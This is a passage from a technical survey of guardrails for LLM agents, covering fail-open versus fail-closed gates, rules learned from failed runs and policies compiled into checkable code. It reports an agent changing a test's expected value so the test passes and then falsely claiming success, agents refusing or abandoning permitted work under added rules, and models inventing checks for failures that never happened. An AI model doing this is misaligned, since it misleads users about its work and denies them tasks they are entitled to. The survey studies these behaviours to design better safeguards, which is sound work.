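Suppose allowing a forbidden cancellation costs the airline $400, and refusing a permitted one costs $15 in staff time and goodwill. If 5% of cancellations are forbidden, failing open costs an average of $20 per call and failing closed costs about $14, so the gate should fail closed. If only 1% are forbidden, failing open costs $4 and failing closed costs about $15, so the gate should fail open.

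If an attacker can crash the check on purpose, v may be close to 1 rather than the usual violation rate, because the attacker will send the crashing input with a forbidden call. Constraints against attackers should therefore fail closed, like those on changes that are hard to undo. Naik and colleagues' relevance and cost check could safely fail open, because a redundant lookup wastes only a little time and money.

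The harm from failing closed depends on how often the check lacks an answer. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software connecting it to the benchmark rather than violations. On DTap, agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks with LeanGuard that they had solved without it, and in 103 of these the first failure was a fail-closed error. Most of the rest needed a permission that the researchers had withheld. The problem would be worse for a coding agent, because LeanGuard can't predict the effect of a general shell command. It refused all 2,728 that agents proposed.

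Sending uncertain cases to a person is a compromise between the two. Yan built a separate prototype in which a model sorts tools into categories and the harness asks the user whenever a rule is missing, the model call fails or the model reports low confidence. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, asking about low-confidence cases reduced the share of banned tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of other tools needlessly stopped or sent for review from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them with high confidence, and neither failing closed nor asking a person helps with an error that the check doesn't detect.

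## Writing a constraint from an observed failure

A check misses whatever its author didn't foresee, so developers often write a new rule after reading a run that went wrong. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a shipping calculator without changing its tests. One test checks that a 2 kg parcel costs $5, but the program returns $7. The agent changes the $5 in the test to $7, reruns it and reports that everything passes. Customers still pay $2 too much, but no tool raised an error, so this is another silent violation.

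The rule "never edit a test file" would have prevented this failure, but it would also stop the agent from writing tests for a new feature, which is a normal part of its work.

### From a failed run to a narrow rule

A developer can reach a narrower rule in six steps:

1. **Locate the wrong action.** The false report came last, but the edit to the test did the damage.
2. **Identify the condition that made it wrong.** Changing an expected value is fine when the test is out of date. Here the test was right, the program had a bug, and the user had ruled out changes to the tests.
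3. **Generalise.** The rule should drop the shipping calculator and the $5, but keep whatever determines when it applies.
4. **Add exceptions.** A user may ask the agent to correct a test.
5. **Name a safe alternative.** The agent should fix the program and run the original test again.
6. **Try the rule on unseen tasks.** These should include some where editing a test is the right thing to do.

Only some failures justify this effort. *GuardianAgentBench* aimed its three checks at the most common failures in its classification. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) adds three conditions that a failure must meet. The agent must have shown that it can do the task, for example by passing on a second attempt. The harness must be able to observe some sign of the failure before it happens. And a limited intervention must be able to change the outcome without supplying the solution. If an agent fails because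 it doesn't know the right algorithm, the first condition isn't met, and no rule about its procedure will help.

In one of their examples, an agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it responded, and finished. The server was running inside the agent's shell session, so it stopped when the session ended, and the benchmark's test couldn't reach it. Their rule applies only if the task description asks for a server or something similar that must stay reachable. The harness records how the agent launched the server and whether a separate command later reached it. If the agent tries to finish before it has launched the server detached from the session and tested it separately, the harness makes it take another turn and tells it to do both. The rule contains no server code and doesn't name the task.

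Agarwal and Jain tested each candidate rule on tasks where it should apply and on similar ones where it shouldn't. They dropped several broad rules, including a general demand for deeper verification, because tasks tended to break when those rules fired.

### AgentGuard's five fields

The edited test is also the worked example of Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, whose system, AgentGuard, learns rules from recorded failures of coding agents. It first summarises each failure as a finding with five parts: the context, the action, the outcome, the supporting evidence, and the stage of the work. It then turns the finding into a rule with five fields:

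| Field | For the edited test | How AgentGuard fills it |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task requires a source-code fix and the test exposes the bug | From the finding's context |
| DoNot | Change the test's expected result to get past the failure | From the action |
| Unless | The task explicitly requires correcting the test | From task conditions that would permit the same action |
| Instead | Fix the program and rerun the test | The smallest alternative that avoids the bad outcome |
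| ApplyAt | While changing the project and checking the result | From the stage |

Here is how the rule would apply to different requests about the shipping calculator:

| The user's request | May the agent change the expected $5? |
|---|---|
| "Fix the price bug and leave the tests alone." | No |
| "The price is now $7, so update the test." | Yes, under Unless |
| "Add tests for international parcels." | The request doesn't involve that test |
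| "Make the tests pass." | Unclear |

The last request doesn't establish whether the program or the test is wrong. The agent would have to look for other evidence, such as a price list, or ask the user.

Writing one rule per failure would soon produce an unmanageable list. Dai and Wang merge two rules only if they restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions and give the same alternative. A general rule can replace a specific one if it keeps the exceptions and doesn't restrict additional legitimate behaviour. Each final rule must rest on evidence from a run, depend on something observable before the action, offer a clear alternative, and not interfere with legitimate work. This process reduced 461 findings to 15 rules in five groups, and the agent loads only the group that fits its current work.

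AgentGuard's rules are instructions in the model's context. They don't change the agent's permissions or intercept its actions, so if the model ignores the rule about tests, the edit goes through. A gate for the same failure might look like this:

```
on edit_file(path, change):
    allow  if path is not a test file
    allow  if the change only adds new tests
    allow  if the user asked for changes to existing tests
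    refuse otherwise: "Fix the program and rerun the test"
```

Code can check the first two conditions, but checking the third requires either having a model read the request or asking the user. The gate is also broader than the original rule because it doesn't check whether the test exposes a bug. For example, it would block an agent from updating a test after renaming a function. The gate would need to cover shell commands too, since they can change the same file without calling `edit_file`.

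### AgentGuard on unseen tasks

Dai and Wang started with 642 documented failures from 382 tasks. They built the rules from 282 of the tasks and kept the other 100 for testing. Each test task is a multi-step job containing one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without:

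| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal action, such as an out-of-scope edit or unsupported claim | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Completed the task successfully | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Successful completion rose, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 21.7 points for the increase. A run counts as successful only if it finishes all the legitimate work, contains no abnormal action and handles the trap correctly, so the rate can rise without the agent getting more work done. The share of runs that finished all the legitimate work fell by 7 points. That drop could be due to chance, but the increase in unnecessary refusals could not.

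Reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs. They found 129 safety gains, 32 adverse effects and 139 runs with no attributable effect. Of the 32 runs with adverse effects, 25 lost legitimate work, six had a new abnormal action, and one had both. Another 29 runs lost legitimate work but gained in safety, and these count among the 129. In total, the rules led to lost legitimate work in 55 runs, or 18%. The agent often responded to a rule by giving up on parts of the job that it could still have done safely.

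The reduction in abnormal actions is large enough that it is probably real, but its size is less certain. The reviewers could see from the record which runs had the rules, so their close agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. All the runs used one repository and one model, and every task contained a trap. Ordinary coding sessions have fewer traps, so the rules would have less to prevent and the unnecessary refusals would matter more.

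### Is it the rule or the interruption?

Any extra instruction might lead the agent to look at its work again, but Dai and Wang didn't compare their rules with a general reminder to be careful. Agarwal and Jain tested this possibility by replacing the targeted instruction with generic review text of similar length, given at the same moments. They also tried telling the agent to verify or reconsider its work on every task.

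Their 14 eligible tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs with automatic tests. With two attempts per task, each condition had 28 attempts:

| Condition | Passed |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 (39%) |
| Targeted rules | 17 (61%) |
| Generic text at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| Always verify | 11 (39%) |
| Always reconsider | 12 (43%) |

The difference between the targeted rules and the generic text was 25 points, with a 95% interval of 7.1 to 46.4, but the planned significance test gave p = 0.061. The agents' behaviour differed more clearly. Among attempts that software could classify automatically, agents took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 with the targeted rules and in at most 14 of 24 under any other condition. This suggests that a rule's content matters, but the rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so the experiment tests new attempts more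 than new tasks. Agarwal and Jain work for Failproof AI, a vendor in this field.

Most of these rules only instruct the agent at a particular moment, but two of the eight kinds refuse a call. One of these prevents the agent from opening a damaged database in a way that could change it until the agent has copied all the database's files. Refusal has a clear advantage here because opening the only copy can destroy the data the agent is supposed to recover.

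### Prompted rules against checked rules

A user's correction also records a failure. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections such as "You left debug files again" from 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. They wanted to know whether agents obey a correction when it is available in a later task.

Their diagnostic has 19 tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed the user's preferences. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

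| What the agent had | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope and explicit checks | 70.1% |

Selecting only the relevant rules made almost no difference, so having too many rules in the prompt wasn't the main reason the models failed. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then didn't follow it. For the debug files, the checked rule applies when a task may create temporary files, and it tests what is left in the workspace at the end.

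The 15-point lead over having all the rules as text doesn't come from checking alone, because the checked rules also describe more precisely when they apply. A larger experiment separates the two better. Zhou and colleagues had TellOnce, their system, learn rules from simulated users' corrections, then froze the rules and gave the agent new tasks. They compared giving the agent the relevant rules as text with the full system, which also checks its work. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference:

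| Agent's model | ClawArena, text | ClawArena, checked | MemoryArena, text | MemoryArena, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 39.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 68.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Checking helped a lot on ClawArena, where agents work through a long series of questions in a changing set of files. It helped much less on MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks, where the text had already prevented most violations. The agents' task scores hardly changed. A developer could therefore try a plain instruction first and add a check if the agent keeps breaking it, provided the first few violations wouldn't do much harm.

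One weakness in this comparison is that GPT-6 Luna both performed the model-based checks during the run and scored the violations afterwards. If it misreads a preference, the check may steer the agent towards the same misreading, and the model would then score that as compliance.

The checks also don't guarantee compliance. TellOnce can reject an action before it runs, or prompt the agent to correct a file or rewrite a reply before the user sees it. In these tests, it allows three such revisions per user message, then records any remaining violation and lets the answer through. If a check lacks evidence, it doesn't intervene.

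### Testing the check before using it

TellOnce tries to catch bad checks before they do the kind of damage that Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate did. First, a model decides whether ordinary code can check the rule, whether the check needs a model, or whether the rule should remain an instruction. Unclear rules stay inactive. For the checkable ones, validation works as follows:

1. The model writes the check and between three and nine test cases. They include compliant cases, violations and cases where the rule doesn't apply, each with an expected answer.
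2. A separate model call reads the rule, the check and the cases without the expected answers. It judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels every case itself.
3. If the labels agree, the system runs the check on every case.
4. If every result is correct, the check becomes active. Otherwise the model revises it, for up to three rounds.
5. If it still fails, a clear rule stays in the prompt as an instruction without a check.

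One example is the correction "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." Suppose a comment explains that the program retries once because an old proxy drops idle connections. An edit that rewords the explanation should pass, but one that keeps the retry and deletes the explanation should fail. The rule doesn't apply to edits in other projects. If the check can't access the earlier version of the file, it should return "unknown", because it has nothing to compare with the new one.

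In a separate test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly declined to build checks for all 19 that it couldn't judge from the available evidence. For eight of the 12 checkable rules, it produced a check that passed all its cases. The other four would have remained instructions that an agent could ignore, which is a drawback of strict validation.

This procedure catches a check that doesn't match its rule. It is less likely to catch a rule that doesn't match what the user meant, because the test cases come from the rule. The author and the reviewer were also the same model in the main experiments, so they may share a misunderstanding. Replaying the check on past runs that the user was happy with would give independent evidence, because it could reveal false blocks in cases the model hadn't thought of.

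### Rewarding a model for repairs that work

AgentGuard and TellOnce use models to turn failures into rules. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to repair a harness. This 9-billion-parameter editor reads a batch of failed runs and writes a patch in code, leaving the agent's own model unchanged. The patch can add guidance at the start of a task or before each decision, block or change a proposed action, and respond to a tool's result.

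To score a patch, the researchers install it and rerun every task in the batch, including those that the agent had already solved. Let $R_i^0$ be the agent's score on task $i$ before the patch and $R_i^P$ its score afterwards. For a valid patch on $n$ tasks, the editor's reward is the average change:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^P - R_i^0\right)$$

If a patch fixes three of ten tasks and breaks one, its reward is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. A patch that won't run gets zero, and one that breaks more tasks than it fixes gets a negative reward. During training, the editor writes eight patches for each batch and becomes more likely to write patches like those that scored above the average of the eight.

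Shao and colleagues tested the trained editor with a Qwen3.5-9B agent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 31.2% | 42.2% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| DBBench (database queries) | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| Average | 44.3% | 53.6% |

The editor had seen failures from the tasks on which these patches were tested. In a stricter test, it saw ten failures per benchmark, and the resulting patch was applied to the remaining 1,270 tasks. Success on those tasks still rose by an average of 8.9 points over three repetitions. In the same test, patches from two much larger models not trained as editors lowered success by 4.3 and 0.4 points.

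Much of this gain comes from guidance and recovery rather than constraints. On WebShop, however, removing the checks on proposed actions reduced the success rate to 31.5%, about the same as with no patch. One of these checks blocks a purchase if the price is over budget or the agent hasn't selected a required option. In one task, the agent tried to buy a hairpiece without choosing the colour the customer wanted. The check blocked the purchase, and the agent then selected the colour and bought the item. In that batch of ten tasks, successes rose from two to five, including both original successes.

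### A repair that broke every task

A capable model can also write a harmful repair. When Shao and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as an untrained editor on ALFWorld, its patches reduced the agent's success rate on 500 tasks from 41.6% to 35.4%. Of its 39 valid patches, 21 lowered success in their batch, 12 raised it and six made no difference.

The worst patch reduced the successes in a batch from seven out of ten to zero. It estimated which stage of the task the agent had reached, then forced the action that seemed to come next. In tasks with two objects, it made the agent put down the first before collecting the second, overriding decisions the agent had previously made correctly.

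The WebShop check was much safer than the ALFWorld patch for two reasons. It tested facts that the harness could observe, such as whether the agent had selected a colour, while the ALFWorld patch relied on a guess about the agent's progress. The WebShop check also just refused the purchase and let the agent choose another action. A wrong refusal can still stop a task, but forcing a wrong action changes the environment and may leave the agent with more to undo.

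Rerunning the batch would have exposed the problem with the ALFWorld patch before anyone deployed it. But a reward based on reruns still allows some damage, because it measures the average. One of the trained editor's patches fixed six household tasks that had failed and broke the only one that had succeeded, yet it received a reward of 0.5. A developer who needs particular tasks to keep succeeding would need to require that the agent still passes them, whatever else the patch improves.

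### Checks for failures that never happened

All these methods assume that something went wrong. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when nothing has gone wrong. They showed it 12 short board games, with each move labeled as legal or illegal, and asked it to choose from four checks to apply to the player. One check blocks "a special-rule violation", but the only such violation in the game is an illegal castling move, which the software that generated the games can't produce.

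Five models each did 12 runs per condition. When the researchers inserted an illegal castling move, the models chose the check in all 60 runs. When every move was legal, they never chose it if no square was repeated, but they chose it in 15 of 60 runs when some games happened to repeat a square. In one of those 15 runs, the model claimed that playing the same square twice broke a special rule, but the game has no such rule.

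GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake, so 25% isn't a general rate for language models. Three more models later made it in 2 of 36 runs. The conditions that prevented it are more informative:

- With patterns that don't resemble a common board-game rule, such as moves in the same column, the models chose the check in none of 180 runs.
- With a note that the labels covered every rule of the game, they chose it in none of 60.
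- With a prompt that described "logged games" rather than "failing games", they also chose it in none of 60.

If a developer gives a model a set of runs and asks it to fix the failures, the model may therefore report failures even if there are none. An easy improvement is to ask which failures, if any, the evidence supports.

### Why the invented check stays

Many systems for automatic repair run in a loop, in which a model proposes a change and software decides whether to keep it. Suppose the software scores a set of checks $H$ only by the share of games that show no failure once the checks are in place:

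$$S(H) = \frac{\text{games with no remaining failure}}{\text{all games}}$$

With 12 legal games, the score is 12/12 before the model adds anything. It is still 12/12 with the invented check, so a loop that accepts any change that doesn't lower the score will accept the check. Removing the check wouldn't change the score either, so the score doesn't favor removing it.

Requiring an improvement helps, but the loop can still accept a useless check along with a useful one. If four of 12 games contain real failures, a proposal that fixes all four raises the score from 8/12 to 12/12, and the loop accepts the whole proposal, including any check that contributed nothing.

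Wang and colleagues ran such loops for four rounds, and accepted checks could not be removed. When the software accepted any change that didn't lower the score, the number of runs with the invented check rose from 1 of 60 after the first round to 11 after the fourth. On games with some real failures, a loop that required the score to improve accepted the invented check in 2 of 60 runs. When the model had to cite a game whose failure the check would remove, and code confirmed the citation, no run accepted the invented check, and all 60 still accepted the useful ones.

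The invented check did no direct harm in this experiment, because it could block only illegal castling. If the model wrote its own rule, that rule might ban repeated squares and so block legal moves. The score would still be 12/12, because it doesn't count blocked legal moves.

The same problem makes a falling number of incidents hard to interpret. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes rules after incidents and refines them over three rounds. On 100 sampled tasks for each agent, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for a coding agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 for a simulated robot. These counts are encouraging, but they don't show whether the rules also blocked many legitimate plans.

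A better score also accounts for successful runs. *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026) proposes one that counts the successful runs a rule would wrongly block and the failed runs it would miss, and penalizes long rules. Suppose a developer has 20 runs in which the agent improperly changed a test and 200 good runs, 60 of which include legitimate edits to test files. "Never edit a test file" would catch all 20 failures but block those 60 good runs. A rule with AgentGuard's exception might miss two failures and block only four good runs, but it would score lower than the blanket ban if only failures counted.

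Confirming a failure is easy in a board game, where code can check every rule. For the shipping calculator, someone must confirm that the original test was right and the program was wrong before counting the edited test as evidence of a failure. If the company had in fact raised the price to $7, the original test would have been out of date, and a rule based on this run would lead the agent to restore the old price.

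## Compiling written policies into constraints

Before an airline deploys an agent, its lawyers and managers have usually written rules for who may cancel, who pays for bags and what a basic-economy passenger may change. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* that service staff traditionally followed such a document or experts coded it into support software.

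Writing gates by hand from that document takes an engineer's time, and so does updating them whenever the policy changes. Several groups therefore have a language model compile the policy, which means translating it, before the agent starts work, into rules that ordinary code can enforce. But the code will then enforce the model's mistakes too. Policies written in ordinary language are also hard to translate because they are inherently ambiguous, as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), an earlier version of the FORGE paper, points out.

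### From a sentence to a rule

One sentence in the airline's policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler that *NOMOS* describes turns it into a rule with these parts:

```
type:       forbidden
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tool:       update_reservation_flights
source:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

When the agent calls the tool for changing flights, the gate checks the cabin in the reservation record. If the cabin is basic economy, the gate blocks the call and returns the rule's name with the policy sentence it came from. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the booking is in business class.

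The rule is too broad because the same tool changes the cabin, which another clause of the policy lets basic-economy passengers do. The rule would therefore block the upgrade in task 32, which the reference solution makes before it changes the flights.

The researchers reviewed the calls in successful runs that their compiled rules would have refused. This rule would have refused 15 calls, all of which tried to change only the cabin, and at least four of them should have been allowed. A model acting as judge objected to the other 11 for reasons the rule doesn't test, such as how the agent had presented the price. The researchers' hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so people can misread the sentence too.

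### The four passes

The compiler works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Parse: code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. Extract: a model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block when [condition]", naming the tools they cover. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Resolve: code checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects it if not. It then merges duplicates and keeps the rules that a majority of the five samples support.
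4. Materialize: code writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model must choose its conditions from a fixed list. Code then determines from the chosen condition whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. An earlier version let the model write rules freely, and some came out backwards and blocked the permitted case.

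Prohibitions and preconditions differ when a fact is missing. A prohibition lets the call through because nothing shows that its condition holds, while a precondition blocks the call until the fact appears. The compiler therefore generally uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

The fixed list also means that people still do much of the work. They wrote 34 conditions for the airline, retail and telecom domains, each with the code that evaluates it. The model only matches sentences to conditions and tools. If a clause needs a condition that isn't on the list, the compiler can't turn it into a rule.

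### Rules that cannot work

The model, an open one with 26 billion parameters, proposed 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for the retail shop. Many named real tools but could never have worked properly:

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | The agent can never proceed | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | The customer has to approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
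| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | The rule blocks the tool permanently | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the domain can satisfy the condition | The rule refuses every call it covers | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and code can't narrow it | The rule affects tools the clause never mentions | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The first defect came from a clause in the retail policy that requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, by email or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

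The confirmation defect came from a clause about changes to the booking database. The model applied that clause to eight tools that only look things up or calculate.

In retail, the argument defect involved an instruction to collect all the items to be changed into a list. The model attached this instruction to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, which don't accept a list of items. The same defect can disable a rule, as with the mismatched `recipient` argument described earlier. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, repairing such a rule stopped the 15 attacks that had succeeded but, as noted above, greatly reduced performance on legitimate tasks.

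One of the unsatisfiable conditions required authentication from the airline's agent, which has no authentication tool. A much stronger commercial model made the same mistake in a rule that covered all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call.

Code can find all of these defects by comparing names. Let $T$ be the tools a candidate covers, $E$ the tools that can satisfy its condition, $R$ the arguments the condition reads, and $P_t$ the arguments that tool $t$ accepts. After narrowing confirmation rules to tools that change something, the compiler keeps

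$$T' = \{\,t \in T : R = \varnothing \ \text{or}\ R \cap P_t \neq \varnothing\,\} \setminus E.$$

It rejects the candidate if $T'$ is empty, or if the condition needs a tool to satisfy it and the domain has none. For the retail authentication rule, $E$ contains the two authentication lookups. Removing them leaves a rule that blocks the other tools until one of the lookups has succeeded, which is the clause's intended meaning.

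The check tests each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. If each rule blocks the tool that satisfies the other, both pass the check and the agent gets stuck.

The percentages in the table can count the same mistake more than once, because the model read each policy five times and could repeat a misreading. For example, the five airline candidates that demanded confirmation for lookups may all come from a single misreading. A separate experiment avoids this problem by counting rules after the compiler has merged duplicates. Without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked, while with the checks, every remaining rule could work.

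### Replaying the rules on recorded runs

A rule can pass all of these checks and still be the opposite of the written policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending the request while the bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send it.

To catch such rules, the researchers replay them over recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. For each pairing of a rule and a tool, they calculate the share of calls in successful runs that the rule would have refused. They flag the pairing for repair if that share is 90% or more. The replay requires no model calls or new tests.

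The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of all successful runs included a payment request, so deploying the rule could have done serious damage. But the rule also covered the tool that restores a suspended phone line, which should be blocked while a bill is overdue, and it refused none of 44 calls to that tool.

The repair should therefore target the pairing of rule and tool. Detaching the rule from the payment-request tool fixes the fault without changing anything else. Deleting the whole rule would have removed the useful check on phone lines, and reversing the rule's condition would have made that check wrong.

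This is the only faulty pairing the replay caught, and the researchers chose the 90% threshold with it in view. The method also has several blind spots:

- The benchmark may pass a run that contains a forbidden call, so a refusal in a successful run isn't always a mistake. The airline's confirmation rule would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes in such runs, mostly because the agent had made a second change on one confirmation.
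- The recording continues as if the refused call had gone through. A live agent might ask for confirmation and try again, so the replay can't predict how many tasks the rule would spoil.
- Rare mistakes stay below the threshold. The replay didn't flag the basic-economy rule.
- If the agent never called a tool in a successful run, there is nothing to count. This happened with the tool that sends compensation certificates.
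- A clause that the compiler missed has no rule to replay.

### Results on τ²-bench

The researchers tested 10 compiled rules on the 50 airline tasks and 5 on the 114 retail tasks. The 26-billion-parameter model played both the agent and the customer. The researchers counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, because checking with the compiled rules would have found no violations among the calls those rules allowed.

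| Domain | Gate | Calls that could change data | Violations | Rate if each change needs its own "yes" | Rate if one "yes" covers several announced changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The retail figures are easier to interpret because nearly as many changes went through with the gate as without it. Of the 40 violations that remained, 21 broke two clauses that had no compiled rule. One clause limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The compiler had found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 in the airline policy.

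In the airline domain, the gate blocked 226 calls, and the number of calls that went through fell by two thirds. The single-attempt success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, but a result with a second model suggests caution about this gain. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent and the same ten rules, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. That agent made only 28 database-changing calls in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing in the database. By Kang and colleagues' count, 24 of the 50 airline tasks require a refusal, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%. Much of Llama's gain probably came from these tasks.

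The compiled rules did about as well as rules from other sources. The airline agent's success rate was 42.8% with the 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% with rules that a commercial model compiled for $1.02. The lead over the hand-written rules is barely statistically significant (0.4 to 9.6 points), and it disappears on the stricter measure of five successes in a row. Other teams can inspect the rules but can't rerun the compiler, because the company that built it hasn't released it.

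### What one "yes" covers

The last two columns of the table differ because one clause can be read strictly or leniently. Before making changes to the database, the agent must list the details and get the customer's explicit confirmation. Suppose the agent proposes changing a flight and adding a bag, and the customer answers "yes". On the strict reading, the "yes" covers only the flight change, so adding the bag without asking again is a violation. On the lenient reading, it covers both.

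The gate enforces the strict reading, and even a failed attempt at a change uses up the customer's confirmation. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gate refused the corrected retry. The agent only needed to ask the customer to confirm again, but it told them about a "system restriction" and handed the case to a human.

Whether the gate helps in retail depends almost entirely on how this clause is read. On the strict reading, the gate raised the share of runs that completed the task without any violation from 41.0% to 47.8%. On the lenient reading, the share was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. In the airline domain, the gain is significant on either reading (15.2 or 12.0 points).

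The same problem came up in an audit of the violation counts. The researchers had a second model judge 160 calls, and its verdicts differed from those of their hand-written rules on 77. The records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules in three. Another 43 could not be settled from any record, because they came from different readings of the confirmation clause.

### Checking the code with generated tests

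ToolGuard, built by Zwerdling and colleagues, compiles a policy into ordinary Python code and tests that code. A model links each passage of the policy to the tools it affects and writes example requests that comply with or violate the passage. Software turns the examples into tests, and the model rewrites the code until all the tests pass or the model runs out of attempts.

For example, one test of a seat-availability rule has a customer try to book three economy seats when only two are left. The model writes the flight database's mock response, and the guard should refuse the booking.

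The tests can only be as good as the model's reading of the policy, so Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 more by hand. Guards from the best model passed 82% of these on average across the tools when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. Failures were more common on requests that the guard should have allowed, often because invented code crashed before the guard returned a decision.

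Matching passages to tools is a weak point. GPT-4o, the best model overall at this step, found about 77% of the relevant passages. Adding an unrelated retail policy before the airline's text lowered its combined score for accuracy and coverage from 0.80 to 0.71, and adding it afterwards lowered the score to 0.65. Long company manuals may therefore be harder than the benchmark's short documents. ToolGuard's review screen shows which sentences have no rule yet, which helps because a missing rule is much harder to notice than a bad one.

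With the generated guards, an agent's success rate on single attempts rose from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. But in all 22 tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the test barely measures false blocks. When Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard on tasks that required a change, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate, as described earlier. Developers can already try ToolGuard in Langflow, through a guard-generating component documented in *Policies (Beta)*.

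Like other checks on tool calls, ToolGuard can't catch steps the agent skips. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by compiling the policy into a graph of required steps, tracking the customer's open requests and guiding the agent to the next step. The paper reports an average gain of 20 points in the share of tasks solved on all four attempts.

### Proving the code correct

Tests cover a limited number of cases, while a proof can cover every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write both the policy code $p$ and a formal contract for it. A program verifier then tries to prove

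$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that whenever the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the code runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises the code or the contract.

For the airline, part of a contract could require the code to return "refuse" whenever the booking is more than 24 hours old and no other cancellation condition holds. A proof would show that the code does this for every combination of inputs. But VeriGuard uses a language model to fill in those inputs during the run. If that model took the booking time from the customer's message in task 48 instead of the record, the proven code would meet its contract and still approve a cancellation that the policy forbids.

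VeriGuard reduced attack success on Agent Security Bench to zero with all four models tested. A simpler guard that asked a model whether each action broke the policy also reduced it to zero, but average task success on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with VeriGuard (63.3% against 40.2%). Some of that lead may come from explaining refusals to the agent, since task success was only 44.6% when VeriGuard blocked the tool call without an explanation.

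When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so the proofs could do little to improve these results. Proofs are more valuable for rare inputs that neither the benchmark nor the tests contain.

They also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking that the contract expresses what the user meant. The same applies to *interwhen* (2026), in which a model writes a specification from the policy, then a checker in Lean with a proof that the checker agrees with the specification. LeanGuard, for instance, enforced a retail rule stricter than the shop's policy despite its proof.

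*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver during the run to check each proposed call against logical constraints. According to *NOMOS*, a person translates the policy into these constraints with a model's help. The method suits rules that combine several amounts, dates or categories, because the developer doesn't have to write a separate procedure for every combination. However, the solver checks calls against the translation, not the original policy.

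### What each check guarantees

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing names and arguments | Each rule, taken alone, can work with the available tools | The rule's meaning |
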